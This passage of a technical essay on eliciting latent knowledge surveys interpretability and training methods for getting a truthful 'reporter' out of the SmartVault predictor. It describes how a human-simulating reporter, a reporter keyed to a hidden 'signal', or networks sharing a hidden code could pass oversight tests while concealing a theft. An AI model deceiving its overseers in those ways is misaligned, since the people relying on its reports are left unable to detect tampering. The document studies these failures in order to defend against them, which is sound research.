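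The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already contained some knowledge of those documents. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns that a verbaliser's descriptions may reflect its own knowledge of the world more than the target model's. It also found that a common test of such methods can be passed without access to the target's activations. Using a copy of the target reduces the mismatch between the two models, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a system trained for one model loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of it. But using a copy doesn't show whether a particular statement came from the activations or from the verbaliser's own parameters.

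### Compressing the state before reporting

Other entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest wanted to remove information from the predictor's state before the reporter could use it. A compressor would produce a short summary, Z, that is enough to answer a large set of questions, and the reporter would see only Z. Developers could make Z as short as possible, or penalise any Z from which another AI could rebuild the footage. The entrants hoped Z would keep the facts about the vault and lose the details that reveal what a person will believe. Unlike a limit on which activations the reporter reads, this approach lets the compressor combine activations in any way.

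However, the compressor can itself simulate the human. It would work out the probability a person would give each possible set of answers after watching the footage, then assign the shortest codes to the sets that person considers most likely. If the person thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, the code for "safe" takes only −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.014 bits on average when the compressor encodes many such answers together. Another AI could learn only what those answers imply about the footage from the summary. The summary also reproduces the person's mistakes, so a reporter that reads it would say "safe" after a theft hidden from the camera.

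This summary can be shorter than any summary that supports direct translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. Limiting the summary's length therefore favours the wrong reporter.

The computation may be impractical. The most obvious method lists every possible world, and 30 independent yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰ worlds, about a billion. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder, and that the counterexample requires a way to approximate the best code with little computation. It expects the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate a person in others.

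## Does intervening on the network show which mapping is right?

A probe can read a category perfectly from a feature that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no connection to anything later in the network. The model behaves exactly as before, but a probe on the new neuron identifies gender without error.

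In the SmartVault example, people have reason to trust the reporter because the predictor needs information about a theft to forecast the footage. That reason no longer applies if the reporter reads something the predictor doesn't use. Researchers can check whether the predictor uses the activations the reporter reads by changing them and observing the predictor's output.

### Swapping part of one run into another

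The standard test is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It compares the network with a human-level model, a short algorithm whose steps people understand. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. To test whether certain activations encode the carry, researchers:

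1. run the network on a base input, "The sum of 27 and 64 is", where the carry is 1 and the answer is 91;
2. run it on a source input, "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where the carry is 0, and save the activations in question;
3. run the base input again, replace those activations with the saved ones, and let the network compute everything that follows;
4. make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives 81, because 2 and 6 add up to 8 with no carry;
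5. check whether the network also outputs 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

| Base | Source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 (carry 1) | 18 + 11 (carry 0) | 81 | 81 | Yes |
| 18 + 11 (carry 0) | 27 + 64 (carry 1) | 39 | 39 | Yes |
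| 35 + 48 (carry 1) | 27 + 64 (carry 1) | 83 | 83 | Yes |
| 42 + 13 (carry 0) | 26 + 37 (carry 1) | 65 | 55 | No |

The accuracy is 75 per cent. The third pair has the same carry in both runs, so swapping activations that have no effect would also get that pair right, for an accuracy of 25 per cent.

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same observations. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, a 2026 paper on auditing networks, an auditor watches networks classify images of coloured digits, but sees only images in which the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. Colour and size therefore always agree, just as the two reporters agree on every correct label. The paper proves that however many images the auditor sees, for any explanation the auditor gives, there is some network that fits the observations but for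 which the explanation mispredicts at least 36 per cent of interchange interventions.

In the SmartVault, developers could take the activations that a reporter reads as "the diamond is gone" from a forecast of a theft and copy them into a forecast of a quiet night. They could then check whether the predicted footage shows an empty pedestal. But if a thief has hacked the camera, people expect the same footage whether or not the diamond is there, so developers would learn nothing from an unchanged forecast. They would need a later, visible event that depends on the diamond. If the theft relies on a mechanism that nobody understands, the human-level model may also predict the wrong consequences, and a correct reporter would then fail the test.

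### Training a search for the right part

Researchers usually don't know which activations to swap, and a category may be spread across many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the part by training. If h_base and h_source are the activations at one layer in the two runs, the new activations are:

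h_new = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula copies the source run's values along those directions and leaves everything else as it was in the base run. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the algorithm's answer more likely after the swap. In the original method, researchers choose the number of directions by hand, while the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with P.

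Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations: whether two things are equal, and whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "dog" implies "animal". Inside the part that encoded implication, they found smaller parts that encoded which words the network had read, so a perfect score didn't mean that the network used "implies" as a basic unit. They could not break down the equality relation in this way.

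### Does the search create what it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that DAS can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third activation passes information from the input to the output in ordinary runs. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

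Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two axes changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The second activation moves away from 0 because the first activation differs between the two inputs. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researchers had swapped the third activation, which they left unchanged.

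Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. A typical sentence introduces Mary and John, names John again as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient's name, so the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model detects the repeated name and found no significant contribution from one block of neurons in layer 8, but DAS found an effective direction there. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The residual stream is the running total of the layers' outputs, which later layers read.

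| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the block of neurons, most of the effect depended on a component that later computation doesn't use. In the residual stream, the effect remained without that component, and Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction there is faithful to the network's computation. They also think dormant pathways explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact it gives even when those weights don't store that fact.

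In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. A genuine representation can have a component along directions that later layers ignore, so finding one doesn't prove the representation false.

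The three-activation network partly supports this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that with different axes, the "illusory" direction would be the one that carries the signal, but argue that a similar change in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as a block of neurons and the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a network's components determine which directions are its own.

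### Comparing a part with the whole

With a more recent test, researchers don't have to decide this. Copying the whole state from the source run involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself does at that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

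In a two-dimensional example, the state changes by (1, 0) between two runs, and the output rises by 1 for each unit along either axis. Copying the whole state from one run into the other raises the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this moves the state 0.354 units along the second axis, where the runs don't differ. Copying only along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.207. If the output depended only on the second axis, copying the whole state would have no effect, but copying only along (1, 1) would still raise the output by 0.5.

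DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of this difference to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Just before the output, it gave median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When they trained with a squared error that targeted the effect of replacing the entire input, the median deviation from that target was 3.0 per cent.

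An objective that targets the right effect avoids exaggerating the effect but may not identify the right direction. If the objective depends only on the average effect, it gives the same score to every direction that produces the target effect.

### A false link that passes the test

The model with the extra gender neuron also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping can combine that direction with the gender neuron, so that swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to follow the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", which it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a reversible linear mapping can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

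They produced this false gender rule in Pythia-1B, a small language model. They also found a mapping for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the two dimensions this mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model apparently didn't need them to add. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The same carry signal could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which is unrelated to carrying.

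In the false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. The two directions could be aligned for a rule the model follows, that plural subjects take plural verbs. Checking the angle between them may expose some false mappings, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the directions in a parasite feature don't have to be perpendicular.

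### Any network can match almost any algorithm

DAS normally considers only rotations of the activations. If the mapping can be any reversible function, the test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
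- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second and third assumptions, a powerful enough mapping can recover the exact input from the activations and, for any answer the algorithm requires, find activations that make the network output that answer. It can therefore make every swap succeed, whatever the network normally does.

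The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must output whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm that computes both equalities reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random parameters.

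The test was repeated with language models on the "Mary and John" task. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses a name. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task, but flexible mappings could still align them with the algorithm, and alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a mapping with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, including before the model had learned anything. In these cases the ability to do the task comes from the mapping, because the network lacks it.

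Testing on new cases can expose this. The mapping scored poorly on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. But such a test needs cases where people know the right answer, so it can't include a theft that fools every observer.

### Why simplicity comes back

One response is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings aligned well with the "Mary and John" algorithm only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability. Mappings with one or two layers also became sufficient as training continued. This suggests that we can learn something about the network from how complex the mapping has to be.

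Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that this favours linear mappings, but say they can't formally justify it. Limiting the mapping assumes something about how networks store information, and the test depends on that assumption, so it can't show that the assumption is true. The researchers compare this problem to the unresolved dispute over how to measure a probe's complexity.

For the SmartVault, a limit on how complicated the mapping can be could be both too loose and too strict. Parasite features pass the test even with linear mappings, and translating a very large predictor may require a more complicated mapping than the limit allows. Interventions add evidence about what the network uses, but researchers still have to decide how complicated a correct translation may be.

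### How many explanations fit one network?

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could align with the same network under interventions.

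Larger networks may have more alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A big network has so many possible sets of connections that different sets produce almost the same final activations, and a small difference doesn't change the prediction if the network is confident enough. On real questions, however, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

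Separate networks can also solve the same task differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process their inputs one step at a time, to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. The smallest set of units on which interchange interventions succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

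Having more than one explanation isn't always a problem. For example, a reporter could read the diamond's location from either of two circuits if both always gave the same answer. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through different, defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

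### Letting the reporter define the intervention

Interchange interventions need a human-level algorithm that predicts the output. Abram Demski's objective, which won a prize in the 2022 contest, instead uses the reporter's answers to decide what to change. After the predictor makes a forecast, a person questions the reporter. The person or a random procedure then chooses a hypothetical, such as "What if the diamond had been in the robber's pack?"

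Developers search for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. They recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed activations, then ask the reporter more questions. A person judges whether the new answers are plausible consequences of the hypothetical, and training favours reporters whose answers are plausible.

With the direct translator, the edit should change the predictor's representation of where the diamond is. Recomputing the forecast then gives the consequences, such as the robber leaving with the diamond. With the human simulator, the smallest edit might change only the predicted footage. The predictor computes that footage last, so the edit wouldn't change the predicted events that led to it, and later answers might not fit the hypothetical.

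Intervening is easiest when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this generally holds, since a predictor may store the same fact in different places in different situations. In that case, it isn't clear how to define the right edit, and if the rule is to choose the smallest one, a bad reporter could pass the test by exploiting that rule.

This reporter monitors a small part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If an edit alters the signal, the reporter treats the change as encoding a hypothetical and gives the answers a person would give after seeing the footage and accepting that hypothetical.

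Suppose moving the diamond in the predictor's representation requires changing 500 activations, while encoding "the diamond is in the robber's pack" in the signal requires changing only five. The search for the smallest edit therefore changes the signal. Because the reporter predicts what a person would expect, its later answers are all plausible and it passes every test. But when nobody has edited the signal, the reporter still answers "safe" after a theft hidden from the camera.

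Developers might try to block this by allowing only values copied from another real run, as in an interchange intervention. The copied values would look normal on their own, but combining parts of two runs can produce a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. A reporter could learn to recognise the mismatch between the parts and use it as its signal instead.

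## Can a network be trained to use human categories from the start?

With the objectives described so far, developers train the predictor as usual, then look for a translation of its features without changing them. They could instead train the network so that it has to work with human categories, which would leave much less to translate.

The most direct method is a concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two stages. The first stage, g, predicts a fixed list of labelled categories from the input x. The second, f, computes the final answer from those predictions and nothing else. To identify a bird, for example, the network first predicts its wing colour, beak shape and other attributes, then names the species from them. Developers can train both stages together:

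final answer = f(g(x))

loss = error in the final answer + λ × error in the categories

They can also train the stages independently, training f on the true categories, or sequentially, training f on the predictions of an already trained g. Koh and colleagues compared all three methods with a standard network on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten clinical features such as bone spurs. The error on X-rays is the root mean square error for a severity grade from 0 to 3.

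| Network | Wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same clinical features to assign the grade. It did reduce accuracy on the bird images, especially when the second stage couldn't influence how the first represented the categories.

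In return, people can correct a category and see how the answer changes. Replacing two predicted features with their true values reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottlenecks got about 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9 per cent for linear probes on the standard network.

However, the first stage still learns from human labels, so it could predict what a person would believe about the diamond instead of what happened to it. The bird labels show how this could happen even with visible categories. Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most photographs of its species showed, so if most crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A network could fit these labels by identifying the species and predicting its usual attributes, without reading the wing colour from the picture.

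### When one category carries another

The second stage receives numbers, and it can use any information they contain. Suppose a vault should raise an alarm if the diamond is missing or the camera is faulty. Here is an invented set of predictions for the first category:

| What is true | Predicted probability that the diamond is missing | Rounded prediction | Correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.1 | No | Off |
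| Only the camera is faulty | 0.4 | No | On |
| Only the diamond is missing | 0.9 | Yes | On |
| Both problems | 0.9 | Yes | On |

Every prediction is correct when rounded, but the second stage can ignore the category for the camera and sound the alarm whenever the prediction for a missing diamond is above 0.25. If a guard sees that the diamond is there and corrects that prediction from 0.4 to 0, the correction is accurate, but it wrongly turns off the alarm while the camera is still faulty.

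Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it because the extra information lowers the error in the final answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the category "young".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures. Let c be a true category, ĉ its predicted value and y the correct final answer. As before, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty.

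task leakage = I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y)

leakage between categories = I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂))

Negative values count as zero. If the four situations in the vault are equally likely, knowing whether the diamond is missing removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty about the alarm, while the predicted number removes all of it, so task leakage is 0.62. Although the two true categories are independent, leakage between the predictions is 0.41 if the network predicts the camera's state perfectly.

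A network can have task leakage even when its predictions are accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted every category and every final answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted categories with the true ones, one network still gave the right answers, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a second stage trained on true categories. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

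Mutual information is difficult to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it. They tested it mostly on artificial data.

### What it costs to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to train the two stages independently and round each predicted category to 0 or 1. In the vault example, 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so the number no longer carries information about the camera. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in all the networks they built this way.

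The cost depends on whether the categories are enough to determine the answer. Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the categories from five datasets and trained a second stage on the true values of the rest:

| Dataset | All categories | Some removed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 100% | 78.6% |
| Simple flat shapes | 100% | 74.9% |
| Coloured 3D shapes | 100% | 65.5% |
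| Birds | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 99.9% | 84.0% |

A network without leakage can't do much better than these figures, because the missing information isn't in its categories. A network that passes on probabilities can recover some of it through leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and training often failed when λ was above about 10.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a penalty instead of rounding. The usual objective requires each number to contain its category but allows it to contain other information too. The new term predicts the number from the true category alone and penalises the difference. In the vault example, the best prediction when the diamond is present is 0.25, halfway between 0.1 and 0.4. The penalty therefore pushes both numbers towards the same value, which removes the information about the camera.

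Other designs allow leakage to gain accuracy. Concept embedding models give the second stage a whole list of numbers for each category. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a model identified birds about as well after researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the categories, so most of its accuracy can't have come from the categories people had labelled.

A low leakage score doesn't establish that a network uses its categories either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic design, but only 0.002 for the ECBM design. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its categories. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, counting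 any such bypass as a route for it. To find out whether a network uses a category, a developer therefore has to check how the network reaches its answer as well as what the category contains.

### Can independence replace labels?

A bottleneck needs labels for every category. Disentanglement methods aim to find useful features without labels. They assume that a few underlying factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate the data, and they look for features that each change with only one factor. Most also assume that the factors are statistically independent, whereas sparse dictionaries assume that few features are active at once.

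These methods usually train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder converts an image into a probability distribution over a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a sample. A common version minimises:

reconstruction error + β × difference between the encoder's distribution and independent Gaussians

A larger β puts more pressure on the numbers to follow independent bell curves.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't identify the true factors. Suppose z₁ is an object's size and z₂ is its brightness, and both are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

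u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Each new variable also has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. A decoder can reverse the rotation and produce the same images with the same probabilities, so both descriptions fit the data equally well.

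But the new features mix size with brightness. If an object's size rises from 0 to 1 and its brightness stays at 0, the new features change from (0, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). Any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many such pairs of features.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. The proof converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians so that every new variable depends on every old one, and converts the results back to the original distributions. The theorem shows that disentanglement requires assumptions beyond independence about both the data and the method, but not that it fails on every real dataset.

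One such assumption is that the factors aren't Gaussian, which restores identifiability when the data are a linear mixture of them. Rotating non-Gaussian factors usually makes them dependent. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so together they fill a square. After the same rotation, u₁ can reach its maximum of √2 only if z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and then u₂ must be 0. u₁ and u₂ are therefore dependent, so requiring independence rules out the rotation and identifies the factors up to their order and scale. This generally doesn't work when the mixture is non-linear, as it is when a camera turns a scene into pixels.

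Locatello and colleagues suggest using other information, such as labels, the order of events, interaction with the environment, or groups of examples that share a factor. Suppose the images in each pair differ only in size. They would then differ in one true feature but in two rotated features, so an objective that penalises changes in more than one feature would rule out the rotation.

The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. Even with the same measure of disentanglement,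 the best settings for one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another only 59 per cent of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

The assumption that human categories are independent is also questionable. In the vault, "the diamond is gone" and "someone hacked the camera" are correlated, because thieves hack cameras to steal. An objective that requires features to be independent would penalise these two features, even though they are the correct ones. Pairs of examples that differ only in whether a theft occurred would help, but nobody could reliably collect them for thefts that people can't see.

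### Training on judgements of similarity

People can also teach a network how they group things without naming the categories. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that least resembles the others. A person who sees a cat, a dog and a car and picks the car has grouped the cat with the dog.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 images. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, x. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers:

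Sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ

A formula called softmax converts the three similarities into the probability that each pair is the closest:

P(i and j are closest) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

If the similarities are 2 for the cat and dog, 1 for the dog and car, and 0 for the cat and car, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the car is the odd one out.

The training had two steps, because even millions of human choices covered fewer than 2,000 images:

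1. The researchers took SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and learned a linear transformation of its numbers that best matched the human choices. They also estimated how uncertain people were about each choice and trained the model to match that. Its accuracy rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent set by disagreement among people.
2. This model then acted as a teacher. It sorted about 1.3 million images into 500 clusters and gave probabilities for 10 million new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The researchers fine-tuned other vision models to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

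To test the results, they collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of category. The ranges cover the different vision models:

| Images in the triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

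The largest gains were for broad categories. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after training it placed them near other animals. The models could score higher than people because the test compared each answer with the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

The new features were also useful on other tasks. Classifiers trained on them with one labelled image per class were more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is some evidence that human groupings can help a network generalise, as well as make it easier to interpret.

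Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method ignores context, although two objects may be similar for one purpose and different for another. They also note that people and cultures may group things differently. Human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions, so the researchers don't think perfect agreement with them is always desirable.

### Does agreement on similarity show that the network uses the category?

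Similarity judgements don't determine which direction in activation space represents "animal". If R is any rotation, then:

(Rxᵢ)ᵀ(Rxⱼ) = xᵢᵀRᵀRxⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ

Rotating every image's numbers leaves all the similarities unchanged, much as rotating two Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged. Developers still need labels to find the category, though the one-image results suggest they may need fewer.

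The judgements also don't show that the network's output depends on the category, since the activations that separate animals from plants could be as disconnected from the output as the added gender neuron. Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests show that a new classifier can use the improved features, but researchers would have to intervene on those features to find out whether the network itself uses them.

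This training could even make hidden facts harder to recover. Suppose a person sees three clips. The first shows a safe diamond, the second looks the same because a thief who stole the diamond has hacked the camera, and the third shows an empty pedestal. The person picks the third as the odd one out. A predictor that grouped the clips by what happened to the diamond would pick the first, and training would penalise it. Enough training could make the predictor's states for the first two clips so similar that they would be hard for even the direct translator to distinguish. The penalty for moving far from the original parameters might limit this effect.

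### Predicting through human language

A prize-winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest would make a predictor rely on human answers. It replaces the fixed list of categories in a concept bottleneck with questions and answers in ordinary language. The reporter sees the early footage and the actions. A second network asks it questions, then forecasts the rest of the footage from the answers:

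total loss = forecast error + λ × error on questions people can answer

Developers would use reinforcement learning to train the second network to ask useful questions. The labelled questions are meant to keep the reporter's words close to their ordinary meaning.

The forecast error should favour translation because a person's beliefs leave out information that the forecast needs. Suppose 100 clips all look normal, but in five of them a thief has taken the diamond behind a false screen that will later fall down. If the reporter imitates someone who has seen only the early footage, it answers "safe" every time. The second network's best forecast is then a 5 per cent chance of an empty pedestal for every clip, which gives an average error of 0.29 bits per clip. If the reporter instead answers "stolen" in the right five clips, the error falls to zero.

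But the reporter could forecast the whole video and imitate someone who has watched it to the end. It would also answer "stolen" in those five clips, so the forecasts would be just as good, but it would still answer "safe" whenever the screen stayed up. The second network could even skip questions about theft and ask what the camera will show. The forecast error therefore rewards only information that eventually affects the footage, and reporters other than the direct translator can supply that information too.

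The entrants recognised that the second network might ask what the input was, or that the two networks might develop a hidden code. They suggested penalising questions unlike those people ask and answers that are long or unpredictable, but acknowledged that simple penalties wouldn't prevent hidden codes in general.

Such penalties also make it harder to pass on details that the forecast needs. The entrants thought this might do little harm if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, was enough to predict well. The Game of Life shows why it might not be enough. In the human catalogue, an Active object turns into a Stable one on 10 per cent of steps, apparently at random. Forecasting this change from the catalogue gives an average loss of about 0.47 bits per step, however well the network has learned the catalogue. Someone who knew the state of every cell could forecast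 the change exactly, because the rules of the game involve no chance.

Developers could allow more questions, but every extra answer leaves more room for a code. They could also give the second network a direct view of the footage, which Koh and colleagues call a side channel. This would recover the lost accuracy, but the network might then do most of its reasoning without the human answers. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task isn't suited to a bottleneck with the available data if the categories don't determine the answer and nobody can label more of them.

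In the SmartVault, the lost accuracy would matter most when a plan depends on something people have no words for, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors. A predictor limited to human language might fail to predict a thief's attack that relies on such a fact. But the same limit would also make it harder for the SmartVault's search to find a plan that uses such a fact to tamper with the camera.

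## Do several criteria together do what one cannot?

The objectives described so far accept different wrong reporters. A penalty on length may select a human simulator that a penalty on the predictor's computation would reject, and a reporter that passes a consistency check may read activations that the predictor never uses. Developers could combine objectives so that a wrong reporter would have to satisfy all of them to be selected. They could also train a separate reporter with each objective and hope that at least one translates correctly.

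### Heeding any reporter that raises an alarm

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters on the same predictor and treat a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering. They would penalize some reporters for the parts of the predictor's computation they depend on, and others for their size, their running time and the number of predictors they fit. The training data would also vary, from a small set of labels checked with extreme care to situations designed to be as hard as possible for a human simulator. Some reporters would learn from data not used to train the predictor, so that the system couldn't reliably predict how much its human evaluators were able to work out.

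Suppose ten reporters all did well in training, but now nine answer "safe" and one answers "stolen". A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like simulating a person, and a person would have said "safe". The "stolen" answer is therefore more likely to come from the predictor's information about the theft, so developers should take it seriously even though it is outvoted.

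Some contest entrants suggested the opposite, selecting reporters that agree with the rest of the group. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if the group already contains direct translators. If the training objective favors a particular human simulator, most of the group may also agree with that simulator.

Acting on an alarm from any one reporter also makes it safer to try untested penalties. If a penalty happens to favour the human simulator, it adds a useless reporter, but the others can still raise alarms.

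The protection this gives depends on whether the reporters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten reporters misses half of all hidden thefts. If their errors are independent, all ten miss the same theft only 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent of the time. If they all imitate people who misunderstand the camera's software, they all miss every theft that exploits the misunderstanding, and a hundred more reporters of the same kind wouldn't help. Even rare failures matter, because the SmartVault searches through many plans. If it considers 10,000 plans that would hide a theft, about ten get past the ten independent reporters.

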